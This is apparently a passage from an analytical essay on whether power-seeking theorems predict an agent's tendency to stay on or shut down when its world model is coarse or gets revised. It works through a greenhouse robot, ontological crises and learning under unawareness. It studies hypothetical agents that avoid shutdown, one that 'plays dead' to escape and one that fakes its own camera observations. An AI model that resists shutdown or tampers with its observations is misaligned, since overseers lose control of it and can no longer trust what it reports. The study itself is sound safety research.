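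An *MDP homomorphism* is a map from one MDP to another, usually smaller, that preserves rewards and the probability of reaching each group of states. It can merge both states and actions, and can match actions differently in different states. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) gives walking as an example. A walker moves the right leg when the left is planted and the left leg when the right is planted, but can plan with a single action, advancing the free leg. Homomorphisms preserve optimal values (*Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, 2023), so an agent loses no value by planning in the smaller MDP.

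Both definitions include rewards, so whether a merger is exact depends on the goal. If someone rewards the dishwashing agent for being in rooms with striped wallpaper, a striped room and a plain room that used to be bisimilar no longer are.

This puts the optimality and closure premises of the transfer argument in conflict. If none of the agent's possible goals distinguishes the merged end states, merging them is harmless, but closure fails, as it did for the garden agent. If closure holds, some goals do distinguish the merged states (unless the agent is always indifferent among all end states), and an agent with one of those goals may make a worse choice by planning over the merged model.

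For a given goal, an agent that merges states inexactly may still make the same choice as it would with the true states. Rosas proves that the error in the agent's estimated values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of two terms, one for how far the agent is from solving its simplified problem and one for the distortion the simplification introduces. If the estimates for two options are each off by less than half the true difference between them, the agent still picks the better one. In small test problems, Rosas found near-optimal performance with much of the information about states and actions removed. In the next example, the coarse model does not lead to the same choice, because the merged states differ widely in value.

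### Two ways to be off and six ways to be on

A robot tends a greenhouse. In autumn it can shut down for the winter (go left) or stay on (go right). If it shuts down, it can leave the vents open or closed, so there are two end states. If it stays on, it makes the same choice about the vents and also chooses light, moderate or heavy watering, so there are six. The robot's reward depends only on the end state, and the rewards of the eight true end states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

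A fully informed robot stays on with probability 3/4, because each of the eight end states is equally likely to be the best and the robot stays on in six of them. This doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. Three copies of the two shutdown states fit into the six others, so by Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, staying on is at least as good as shutting down for at least three quarters of every orbit.

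Now suppose the robot has spent every previous winter switched off. Its model has two separate shutdown states but only one state for staying on. The robot values that state at M, the mean of the six true rewards. (In Rosas's framework, too, a merged state's reward is a weighted average of its members' rewards. Here the weights are equal.) The robot stays on if both shutdown rewards are below M, which has probability M² for a given M. The overall probability of staying on is the average of M², which equals the square of M's mean plus its variance, or 1/4 + 1/72 = 19/72. This is about 0.26, so the robot usually shuts down.

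The robot compares the better of two rewards with the average of six. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the better of two averages 2/3, while the mean of six averages 1/2. The best of six would average 6/7, but the robot can't plan to reach the state with that reward because its model doesn't distinguish it from the other five.

Next the robot learns that the level of watering matters. Its model now splits staying on into three pairs of states, each with one open-vent state and one closed-vent state. It values each pair at the mean of its two states and compares the best pair with the better shutdown state. The probability of staying on rises to 1069/2240, about 0.48, still slightly less than half. The best pair is nevertheless worth slightly more on average than the better shutdown state, 0.675 against 0.667, because staying on wins by larger margins when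 it wins. A similar gap between a mean and something like a median explains the cases Turner and colleagues found where the action more likely to be optimal leads to less POWER.

The bias can also go the other way. If the model merges only the two shutdown states and keeps the other six separate, the robot stays on with probability 1665/1792, about 0.93.

The table gives these results and a few others. The last column is for robots whose goals attach to model states.

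| Model states for shutdown | Model states for staying on | Stays on, if it averages true rewards | Stays on, if each model state has its own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.26 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 3 pairs | 0.48 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.93 | 6/7 |
| 1 | 3 pairs | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In every row, the greenhouse is the same and the theorem about the true states is correct, but the robot's tendency can be above or below one half.

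The figure of 0.26 depends on the uniform distribution much more than 3/4 does. Consider the robot with a single model state for staying on, and suppose one end state is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. If the valuable state is one of the six reached by staying on, their mean is 1/6, which beats 0, so the robot stays on for six of the eight arrangements, just as a fully informed robot would. Now suppose one end state is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1. If the bad state is one of the six, their mean is 5/6, so the robot shuts down to get a certain 1. This happens in six of the eight arrangements, and the robot is indifferent in the other two. The theorems' sense of "most" requires a tendency to hold in every orbit, so this robot has no tendency in either direction in that sense. As in Tarsney's example, it matters whether the agent is easy or hard to please, because a robot that cares about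 one rare outcome will gamble on the category that might contain it.

### Goals over the model's own states

So far we have given the robot a reward for every true end state, including those its model doesn't distinguish. One could object that an agent has no attitude toward a difference it has never noticed. Turner himself now thinks the theorems are informative about utility functions over an agent's internal planning ontology, rather than about optimal policies for a reward function. On this view, we should draw a new, independent reward for each state in the agent's current model.

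With two model states for shutdown and one for staying on, the robot stays on with probability 1/3. The probability rises to 3/5 after it distinguishes three levels of watering, and to 3/4 after it distinguishes all six states in which it stays on. Each probability is the fraction of the model's end states in which the robot stays on. A robot would stay on equally often if it picked one of these end states at random, or if it judged each category of states by the true reward of one representative member. Turner and Tadepalli include random choosers among the agents their theorem covers, and Rosas describes the second method as the standard form of MDP homomorphism.

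Drawing a new goal after each discovery describes a population of agents with the resulting model, rather than a single agent that must carry over the goal it had before the discovery.

Turner's condition has to hold only for the states on the left, because the argument copies only those. If goals attach to model states, the condition holds when each shutdown category can be paired with a different category of staying on. The original model fails the condition because it has two shutdown categories and only one for staying on. With three pairs the condition holds, so at least half of the goals in every orbit favor staying on or are indifferent, and the actual probability is 3/5.

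If the robot averages true rewards, the condition is stricter, because a relabeling must map whole categories to whole categories of the same size. A single shutdown state can't be swapped with a pair of states, which is why the guarantee fails with three pairs and the probability can be 0.48. But if the model also merges the two shutdown states, all four categories are pairs. Any of the three pairs on the right can then be swapped with the one on the left, and the probability is 3/4, the same as for a fully informed robot. Even a very coarse model can therefore preserve the tendency if it is equally coarse on both sides.

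In practice, that seems unlikely. An agent usually knows some of its options much better than others.

### Refinement

When the robot values a category by averaging the true rewards in it, splitting the category produces a best part worth at least as much as the whole. Splitting a category of staying on can therefore never make a given robot less inclined to stay on, and splitting a shutdown category can never make it more inclined to stay on.

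The order of discoveries then matters. Suppose the robot begins with one category for shutdown and one for staying on, so the probability of staying on is 1/2. If it first learns that it can shut down with the vents open or closed, the probability falls to 0.26. Learning about watering raises it to 0.48, and learning that the vents also matter while the robot is on raises it to 3/4. If the robot had first learned everything about staying on, the probability would have risen to 0.93 and then fallen to 3/4. Both sequences end at the value for the true states. The theorem gives the probability reached if refinement continues until no distinctions remain, but it doesn't determine whether the probability will be above or below one half before then.

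Refinement may also stop early. Rosas proposes that an agent should begin with a coarse abstraction and refine it once the remaining learning error is smaller than the abstraction error. Under this rule, the agent adds detail where its value estimates are poor, whether or not this makes the two sides of a choice equally detailed.

Some refinements make almost no difference because the new states are nearly identical. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study this in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* using a *bisimulation metric*, which measures how much two states differ in their rewards and in where they lead, and is zero for bisimilar states. They start from an MDP with a known reward function in which every nearly optimal policy soon reaches a set of safe states, such as shutdown, that the agent can't leave. They prove that this remains true if the MDP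 changes slightly, for example because one state splits into two that behave much like the original. Specifically, if every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N expected steps, then every policy within ε/2 of optimal in the slightly changed MDP does so in at most N + 1.

Their theorem holds only if no unsafe state in the changed MDP is too close to the safe ones. In their counterexample, every route that used to lead to shutdown leads instead to a "playing dead" state. The agent earns almost nothing there, just as in shutdown, but one action gives it a small chance of escaping at each step. The change is tiny by the bisimulation metric, yet nearly optimal agents never shut down. No other agent could either, since the example removes every route to real shutdown. If we treat an agent's old and new models as the two MDPs, discovering a slight difference among ways of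 being switched off could matter much more than discovering a slight difference elsewhere.

Gunter and colleagues warn that the changes their theorem allows may be extremely small. The theorem wouldn't cover the greenhouse robot's discoveries, which separate states with quite different rewards. But unlike counting orbits, it can predict what happens to an agent whose goal we know.

### Reorganization

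Now suppose the robot learns that mildew spreads in still air and starts classifying outcomes only by whether the vents are open or closed. Each new category contains one of the two shutdown states and three of the six others. This is a reorganization because each new category mixes states that the old model separated into off and on.

Both choices now lead to the same two model states, because the robot can have open or closed vents whether it shuts down or stays on. Shutting down and staying on are therefore equally good under every goal over these categories. This remains true if the robot averages true rewards, because each category has the same average however the robot reaches it. No goal favors either choice, whereas in an even split half the goals would favor each. What the robot does therefore depends on something the theorems don't cover, such as a default setting. Three quarters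 of fully informed robots would still stay on.

A sensible robot might not forget whether it is on or off. If it keeps both distinctions, its model has four end states, off or on with the vents open or closed. This refines the original model by splitting staying on into two groups of three. The probability of staying on is then 1/2 if each model state has its own reward and about 0.37 if the robot averages true rewards. So the exact tie depends on the robot dropping the old distinction, but keeping it doesn't restore the original tendency.

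A reorganization can also create a tendency toward either shutting down or staying on. Suppose the robot starts with two categories, off and on, and then learns about frost, which gets in only if the robot is off and the vents are open. If it now classifies outcomes by whether there is frost, shutting down can lead to either category, while staying on leads only to "no frost". Shutting down is better under a goal that ranks frost higher, and the two options are equally good under a goal that ranks no frost higher, so more goals favor shutting down than staying on. If the robot had instead learned to classify outcomes by whether there are ripe tomatoes in January, which requires staying on, the same reasoning would favor staying on.

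After a reorganization, the old count of options does not predict the new one, or even which choice it will favor. In the greenhouse, the new count can favor either choice or neither, because the end states of staying on contain only a relabeled copy of those of shutting down. If the robot could stay on now and still shut down later, with the vents in either position, staying on could lead to the two shutdown states themselves. In Tarsney's results, this kind of containment survives any grouping of outcomes, so if the robot's model recorded it, no regrouping could make shutting down now look strictly better.

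## What happens to an agent's goals when its concepts change

Power-seeking theorems consider many possible goals over a fixed set of states. An agent that makes a discovery has one goal, which ranks states the agent no longer plans over. The greenhouse robot has avoided this problem so far because its rewards came either from the true end states or from a new draw after each discovery. An agent that has only a ranking of its old categories must somehow turn it into a ranking of the new ones. Whether the theorems' closure premise holds afterward depends on how the agent does this.

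### De Blanc's corridor

When an agent's model of the world changes, a goal defined in terms of the old model may have no clear meaning in the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the agent's model. De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The goal is easy to state in this model because temperature depends on how atoms move. If a quantum model then replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer basic objects and may not appear at all. The agent may predict the future better than before, but it can't tell which futures satisfy its goal.

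His remedy applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent sends a motor symbol, the world moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol that depends on that state. The old and new models can be compared because they use the same motor and sensor symbols.

The comparison produces a function φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities. To choose φ, de Blanc uses only the structure of the two models and ignores the names of the states. He adds a second function, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones (it need not be a true inverse), and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. If T₀ˣ is the old model's prediction of where action x leads, and T₁ˣ is the new model's, then

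φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ

for every action x. In words, translating a new state into old terms, predicting with the old model and translating back should give about what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold with the models' roles exchanged, and their sensor predictions should also agree. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that make the total smallest.

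He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks it should still go to the right end or, stretching plausibility a bit, to the cell one step short of it. His search program settled on several different answers from different random starting points. The best of ten runs gave this correspondence:

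| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 or 3, with probability about 1/2 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translated goal gives 1 to the new right end and 0 to every other cell, as one would expect. De Blanc also observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state. That holds for the two ends, but the middle cell comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

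The corridor goal is easy to translate because the right end has its own sensor reading. But the middle cell's value is always about halfway between the values of cells 2 and 4, so no goal from the old model can make the middle cell the agent's favorite. An agent that had always known about five cells could have wanted to stand there. Permuting the rewards of the five cells therefore gives some goals that no agent with this history could have.

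De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it is too slow for large models. He leaves open what to do when the agent gets new sensors or motors, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when states are continuous. He also wonders whether to abandon the distinction between uncertainty about which model is right and uncertainty about the state within a model. One could instead write a single large model, give utilities for some of its states, and have the agent generalize to the rest.

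Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) still listed ontological crises as an open problem. A University of Tartu thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argues that they are really many problems of varying difficulty, and that one large group involves changes in the model's level of detail. Refinements, which belong to that group, are enough to show how much the method of translating goals matters.

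### Copying the old value

When a discovery splits a state into several, the simplest translation gives each new state the old state's value. De Blanc's φ does this whenever it maps each new state to a single old state with probability 1.

Before its discoveries, the greenhouse robot has two model states for shutting down and one for staying on. With an independent reward for each, it stays on with probability 1/3. When it learns about watering, it splits the staying-on state into three. All three inherit the old state's value, so the robot stays on in the same cases as before. The probability remains 1/3 after a further split into six, and however much the robot learns about its options, although for the eight true end states the theorem guarantees a share of at least 3/4.

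The theorem is still true. For example, a robot might value shutting down with the vents open at 10, shutting down with them closed at 5, and staying on at 0. After it copies these values, the eight end states have one 10, one 5 and six 0s. These rewards can be arranged in 56 ways, which make up the orbit. In 42 of them, or three quarters, the 10 goes to an end state where the robot stays on. But a robot that has copied its values gives the same reward to all six of those end states. Of the 56 arrangements, only the two that do this are possible goals for the robot, and both put the 10 on shutdown.

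Copying preserves the count from whichever model the robot had when it got its goal. If the robot had already known about the three levels of watering, the probability would have stayed at 3/5. Two robots that know the same things about the greenhouse can therefore have different tendencies because one got its goal earlier.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, offers a philosophical case for copying. It imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They might despair because warmth is not a basic part of the world. The article recommends that when a valued thing X turns out to be made of Y, Y take over X's value by default. Heat still exists, and people who valued it can go on valuing it under its new description.

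This is good advice about heat, but it doesn't predict what an agent will do. Arbital grants that an agent that erased warmth from its values would be as consistent as one that kept it. The article's second test is to ask what you would have valued if you had always known the truth. The two tests give the same answer for heat, but they may not in the greenhouse. A robot that had always known six ways of staying on might have valued each differently, which would make the probability 3/4.

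### When a tendency survives a discovery

The greenhouse calculation is an instance of a general condition. Let G be the set of goals the agent might have had before the discovery, and let G′ be the set of their translations. Suppose that a theorem about the new states relies on n permutations, each of which turns a goal that favors shutting down into one that favors staying on. Turner and Tadepalli's proof then needs two more things:

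- Each permuted goal must itself belong to G′.
- Different permutations, or different starting goals, must never produce the same permuted goal.

Given these, every goal in G′ that favors shutdown has n partners in G′ that favor staying on, and no two goals share a partner. So within each orbit, G′ contains at least n times as many goals that favor staying on as goals that favor shutdown. Only the goals that favor shutdown need partners, and those partners only have to come from the permutations that the proof uses, so G′ doesn't need to be closed under every permutation.

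If the agent copies its values, a permuted goal belongs to G′ only if it still gives equal rewards to states that came from the same old state. This generally requires permutations that move whole categories onto categories of the same size, as it does for the robot that averages true rewards. The robot with a single category for staying on has no such permutation that turns a preference for shutting down into one for staying on, so the partners are missing. A robot that began with one pair of states for shutdown and three pairs for staying on does have such permutations, so its probability stays at 3/4 when it splits the pairs.

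When an agent reorganizes its concepts, it can't simply copy the values of its old states to the new ones, because a new state may contain parts of several old ones. It can still use de Blanc's φ to average the old values. If the robot comes to classify outcomes only by whether the vents are open, both choices lead to the same new states, so even a robot that used to value staying on above everything else becomes indifferent between them.

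Some concepts survive a reorganization. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable must account for all the correlation between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure Bob's variable determines hers, whatever his is, exactly when someone could work hers out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. She needs both because Bob might use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable.

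One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can learn the temperature from any large enough portion of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one portion give us no more information about those of another. De Blanc's physicist agent may therefore have less trouble than he feared, since its goal was about temperature. But the theorem assumes that the old and new models agree about the observable things in question, and a discovery often changes some predictions.

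Even if a concept survives perfectly, a goal based on it may not distinguish among the end states. The robot might be able to tell whether it is on from both the hum of its pump and the warmth of its casing, so this concept has a good chance of surviving. But a goal that depends only on whether the robot is on gives all six of those end states the same value, just as copying does, so keeping the old goal faithfully also preserves the robot's old indifference among them.

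### Treating old values as estimates

A robot's goal might instead have always been about the true end states, with its values for model states serving only as estimates. Discoveries then improve the estimates without changing the goal. This describes the robot that averages true rewards, whose probability of staying on starts at 0.26 and ends at 3/4. Closure over the true states holds throughout, because the robot could have had any arrangement of rewards over them. Optimality is the only assumption that fails, and it holds once the model is fine enough.

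It is unclear whether an agent can have such a goal. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes something close. The designer specifies the things that matter, for example with a description and pictures of a particular person, and the agent looks for matching structures in its learned model. When the model changes, the agent can look again. If nothing matches, it fails or keeps searching. Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that a utility function would ideally depend on the actual state of the environment, but that the agent's inferred model is the best available substitute, so errors in the model become errors in the utility function.

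Goals of this kind can still apply after a discovery changes the agent's world model, but they are much less varied than the theorem requires. A specification that mentions only ripe tomatoes gives the same reward to all end states with the same number of ripe tomatoes. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent inside its environment is smaller than the environment and can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. For the same reason, it couldn't store an arbitrary list of rewards for every physical state. It can have only goals with fairly short descriptions, and most ways of rearranging such a goal's rewards among the states have no short description.

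### Goals about observations and histories

De Blanc considers avoiding the crisis altogether by defining the goal over what the agent perceives. The set of possible observation sequences doesn't change when the agent revises its theory of what causes them. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, works this way, since it maximizes the numbers arriving on a reward channel. De Blanc rejects the approach because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its environment. Any signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may find ways to manipulate the signal.

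Suppose the greenhouse has a camera that records a different final picture for each of the eight end states, and the robot's goals can give any value to any picture. With its original model, the robot expects staying on to produce one of six pictures but doesn't know how to choose among them, so it behaves like the robot that averages true rewards. Closure holds as long as the camera stays the same. If someone adds a moisture probe, the set of possible observations changes and the robot needs a translation after all.

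De Blanc's worry about manipulation also affects the count. Hibbard discusses Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent whose reward arrives with its observations will choose to use the box. In the greenhouse, a robot that stays on could hold photographs in front of the camera, including some that show the greenhouse with the robot switched off. Staying on would then offer all eight pictures and shutting down only two of them, so no goal about pictures could make shutting down strictly better. This strengthens the tendency to stay on, but the robot no longer has any reason to look after the tomatoes.

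Turner worked out how the strength of instrumental convergence depends on which parts of a history the goal can take into account. In his example, an agent watches a small black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move it "dies", meaning that its later actions have no effect on what it sees. Suppose there are four pixels and four moves, and compare starting with pixel 1 and starting with pixel 2:

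| What the goal can depend on | Possibilities after pixel 1 | Possibilities after pixel 2 | Guaranteed share of each orbit for which pixel 2 is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last image, and whether the agent is alive | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| The whole sequence of images | 1 | 64 | 64/65 |
| The whole sequence of images and actions | 64 | 64 | 1/2 |

(The 8 in the first row is half of the 16 possible images, because an even number of flips can't reach the rest.)

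In the last row, the tendency to survive disappears, as it did when Ofer's action logger kept recording the moves of a dead Pac-Man. A dead agent can still choose its remaining three actions in 64 ways, so swapping the utilities of the histories in which it dies with those in which it survives turns every goal that favors death into one that favors survival, and vice versa. The argument works in any deterministic environment where every action is always available. Turner expects the best behavior for most such goals to look like random twitching.

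If the goal ignores actions, all 64 ways of being dead must have the same utility. Exchanging utilities would usually break this rule and produce goals outside the permitted set, so the argument for an even split fails. Survival now has 64 possibilities and death has only one, which makes the agent more likely to survive. A failure of closure can therefore create a power-seeking tendency. It can also destroy one, as when copying ties together the six ways of staying on and makes the robot less likely to stay on.

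The greenhouse robot's tendency to stay on disappears in the same way if it sends both a vent command and a watering command even when it is off, and its goals can depend on those commands. There are then six histories in which it stays on and six in which it is off, and a fully informed robot stays on with probability 1/2.

### Choosing afresh, wholly or in part

An agent could also discard its old goal and choose a new one defined over the states of its new model. If it can choose any such goal, closure holds by construction. The robot's probability of staying on then rises from 1/3 to 3/4 as it learns to distinguish the six end states.

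It is hard to see why an agent would replace its utility function with a random one. Hibbard proves, under some usual assumptions, that an agent able to modify its utility function will not choose to. The agent would judge the change by its current utility function, and a random replacement looks bad by that measure. The argument is weaker in an ontological crisis, when the old utility function may not be defined on the new states. Still, a random new utility function is more plausible when designers replace or retrain the agent.

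A mixture of copying and choosing afresh seems more realistic. Someone who likes tea and then learns to tell one tea from another usually still likes tea but develops favorites. Suppose each of the robot's six end states inherits the old value, plus an independent random adjustment between −0.1 and 0.1. The best of the six gains about 0.07 on average, and the probability of staying on rises from 0.33 to about 0.40. For the robot to be as likely to stay on as to shut down, the adjustments have to range up to about 0.24 in either direction. So small new preferences don't restore the tendency that the theorem describes.

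### Values that refer to the world

One could reply that all these methods are wrong to treat goals as being about the agent's model. Someone who wants other people to be happy wants them to actually be happy, and still wants that after adopting a new theory of happiness.

Wentworth's earlier essay *The Pointers Problem* accepts this and shows why it is hard to make precise. The things people value, such as other people, trees and cars, are variables in their models of the world, inferred from what they see and hear. But people care about the real things, not their own estimates of them. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, it is unclear what an AI should do for them, because ghosts don't exist and nothing in the world corresponds to that part of their model. The *pointers problem* is to find out which things in the world, if any, a model's variables refer to. Wentworth thinks many of them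 do refer to something. Even an alien with a very different model could notice that trees form a repeating pattern, so that studying one tells you about others.

In an example from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build an agent to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. When it sees evidence of quantum physics, its simplest explanation is that a giant computer made of such atoms is simulating everything it observes. It then tries to maximize diamond in the universe outside the simulation. In effect, it is indifferent among all outcomes in the world it is in. Permuting the rewards of those outcomes leaves its goal unchanged, and the theorems count this case as a tie.

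We would like the agent to decide that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons and keep making diamonds. The article calls this *utility rebinding* and says that nobody has a formula for it. A commenter objects that the difficulty comes from writing the goal into a hard-coded model, and that an agent that had learned what a word refers to could repeat that learning process after its model of physics changed. I find this persuasive for agents that learn their concepts, though it leaves open whether the process would give the answer we want.

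If rebinding works, it stops the robot's values from freezing. A robot that cares about the health of its plants may have assigned a single value to staying on only because it didn't know that watering affects them. Once it knows, the six end states have different values, though its goal hasn't changed. But the facts about plants now determine which end state is best. If every robot that might be in the greenhouse cares about the plants, and they do best with moderate watering, then all the robots stay on. If the plants need a cold, undisturbed winter, all of them shut down. For the theorem's count to be relevant, other robots would have to care about other things, with enough variety to supply the missing permuted goals, and values that refer to the world need not be that varied.

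The diamond example shows how limited the range of goals an agent might end up with can be. Once the agent learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to people deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, and treats it as a question of value that the old goal may not answer. The agent could reasonably value both kinds of diamond or only the ordinary kind. Swapping the two isotopes in the second goal produces the goal of valuing only carbon-14 diamonds, which an agent that started out wanting diamonds is very unlikely to adopt.

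## Learning when some states and actions are still unknown

One defense of transfer is that an agent eventually corrects its model. For example, the greenhouse robot that averages true rewards goes from a 0.26 probability of staying on to 0.75 as it learns to tell the end states apart. If agents generally keep learning until their models are right about everything that matters, a theorem about the true states at least predicts how they eventually behave.

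Several formal models of learning let us test this. Each of the main ones has a single fixed MDP, and the agent starts out knowing about only some of the MDP's states or actions. This matches the fixed-set reply to Kauffman, since discoveries expand what the agent is aware of, not what is possible. The environment supplies the rewards, so the agent's goal already covers states it hasn't discovered. The remaining premise to test is optimality, in particular whether an agent that starts with gaps in its model comes to act as an optimal policy would.

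### MDPs with unawareness

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) extends an ordinary MDP with a list of the states and actions that the agent is aware of at the start, and a special *explore* action that the agent can take in any state. Exploring doesn't move the agent to a different state, but it may reveal an action that the agent didn't know it had.

The *discovery probability* D(j, t) is the chance that the t-th exploration attempt reveals a new action, given that j actions remain to be found and all earlier attempts failed. How it changes with t depends on the kind of search. D rises when someone feels for the power button on a new phone, because each failure rules out a spot. It falls when someone looks for a proof, because each failure gives them more reason to suspect that there isn't one. It stays constant if the agent tests items at random from a finite list.

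The explore action stands in for all the details of how an agent comes up with something new. Halpern and colleagues leave those details out on purpose, because an agent may not think of its search the way the modeler does. Someone playing a video game for the first time may think only of the arrow keys, even though the game also responds to eye movements detected by a webcam. An agent that doesn't suspect it is missing something, like the tenant who has never wondered about the kitchen window, has no reason to explore.

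Suppose one useful action remains to be found. The chance that the first t attempts all fail is the product

(1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × … × (1 − D(1, t))

If the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + … grows without limit, this product shrinks to zero, so an agent that keeps exploring will almost certainly find the action. If the sum converges, and no single attempt is certain to succeed, the product never falls below some positive number. Halpern and colleagues prove that this is the dividing line for learning:

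- If the sum diverges, an algorithm exists that learns to get near-optimal reward.
- If the sum converges, then in general no algorithm does. More exactly, there is some fixed shortfall c such that every algorithm falls at least c short of the optimal reward in at least one environment consistent with what the agent knows. This assumes that some actions are still missing and that the highest possible reward is more than the agent can get with the actions it has.

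The negative result is about the worst case, so an agent may still be lucky, or the action it never finds may be useless. But the result holds even if the agent knows how many actions there are, what the familiar ones do and what the highest possible reward is.

Their Example 4.1 shows how little an agent may need to be missing. There is one state and there are two actions. The agent knows the first action, which pays r₁. It also knows that exactly one other action exists and that it pays r₂, which is more. It just doesn't know what the action is, much as a mathematician can know what a proof would be worth without having the proof. Exploring is free, and D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)². The chance that t attempts all fail is then

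(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

Almost everything in the product cancels because 1 − 1/n² equals (n − 1)/n times (n + 1)/n. The chance of failure is 3/4 after one attempt, 2/3 after two and 6/11 after ten, and it stays above 1/2 however many attempts are made. So no policy can have an expected value above the midpoint of r₁ and r₂.

If D(1, t) were 1/(t + 1) instead, the chance of failure would be 1/(t + 1), which goes to zero. Both search processes get harder with every failed attempt, and an agent would have difficulty telling from a few attempts which process it was in.

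Learning time also depends on how fast the sum diverges. If the sum grows at least as fast as log(t), the agent can learn in polynomial time. If it grows only like log(log(t)), learning takes exponential time, which in practice may be no better than not learning at all.

These results assume that having more undiscovered actions never makes it harder to find one. Halpern and colleagues give an example where this fails. Let D(j, t) = 1/(t + j), so that the chance of t failures in a row is j/(t + j). An agent that knows there are at most k actions can stop after 9k failures, with at most a 10% risk of having missed something. An agent with no such limit can never safely stop, because in a world with 9t missing actions, t attempts would all fail with probability 9/10. An inventor is more like the second agent, because even if the set of physically possible actions is finite, its size is not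 a useful limit.

### Optimism about the unknown

The algorithm for the favorable case builds on R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) designed for agents that know all their actions but not what the actions do. The agent always has a complete model, most of which is made up at first. In the model, every combination of state and action that the agent hasn't tried often enough leads to an imaginary state that gives the highest possible reward, R_max, at every step. The agent plans optimally over this model. Once it has tried a combination enough times, it replaces the made-up entry with what it has observed.

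This works because of a property Brafman and Tennenholtz call "implicit explore or exploit." For any α, over a suitable number of steps, the agent either gets an average reward within α of the best achievable or has a probability of at least α/R_max of trying something unfamiliar. The model's estimate of an option's value is never too low, so the plan that looks best in the model looks at least as good as the true optimum. The model is also roughly accurate about everything familiar, so the plan can earn much less than predicted only if it takes the agent somewhere unfamiliar, where the agent learns something. There are finitely many things to learn, so these shortfalls eventually stop.

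R-MAX handles unknown states with little trouble, since the agent can start learning about such a state when it arrives there. Unknown actions are harder, because the agent can't assign an optimistic value to an action it isn't aware of. URMAX, Halpern and colleagues' version of R-MAX, instead assigns an optimistic value to the explore action. The agent explores in each state until D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + … reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is an upper limit on the number of states and δ is the acceptable risk of failure. It then sets the value of exploring there to minus infinity and never explores there again. With ten states, a 5% risk and a constant 1% chance of discovery, reaching this threshold takes 669 attempts per state.

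URMAX doesn't need to know the number of states or actions or the highest reward, because it starts with low guesses and keeps raising them. But it does need to know D, which seems an unrealistic requirement for an inventive agent. People who look for new ideas rarely know how likely the next attempt is to produce one, let alone how that chance will change over the next thousand attempts.

### Learning from an expert

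An agent can also hear about new possibilities from someone who knows them already. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, study *factored* MDPs, in which a state is a list of values for several variables, such as whether it is raining and whether the robot has an umbrella. The agent begins with only some of the variables and actions. An expert who knows the true MDP, and who is cooperative and never wrong, adds to them in three ways:

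- If the agent has been doing badly enough for long enough, the expert names an action that would have been better in the last step. The agent may never have heard of this action.
- Two pieces of advice may conflict, because the expert recommends different actions in two situations that look identical to the agent. The agent then asks for a variable that differed between them.
- If the agent can't find any reward function that fits the rewards it has received, it asks for another variable that affects the reward.

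Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's long-run loss relative to the optimal policy ends up no greater than the expert's tolerance for mistakes. Their proof requires every variable to affect the optimal action in some situation.

Innes and Lascarides tested the method on two standard problems. In Coffee Robot, a robot buys coffee and takes it to its owner, preferably without getting wet. The problem has six yes-or-no variables and four actions, which make 256 combinations of state and action. The robot starts out aware of one action, moving, and one variable, whether its owner has coffee. In Factory, an agent shapes, paints and joins two parts. This problem has 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations, and the agent starts out aware of four actions and one variable, whether the parts are connected. They ran Coffee Robot 50 times for 1,000 steps each and Factory 20 times for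 10,000 steps each. They compared the method with an agent that knew the optimal policy, one that acted at random and one that discarded what it had learned whenever it made a discovery.

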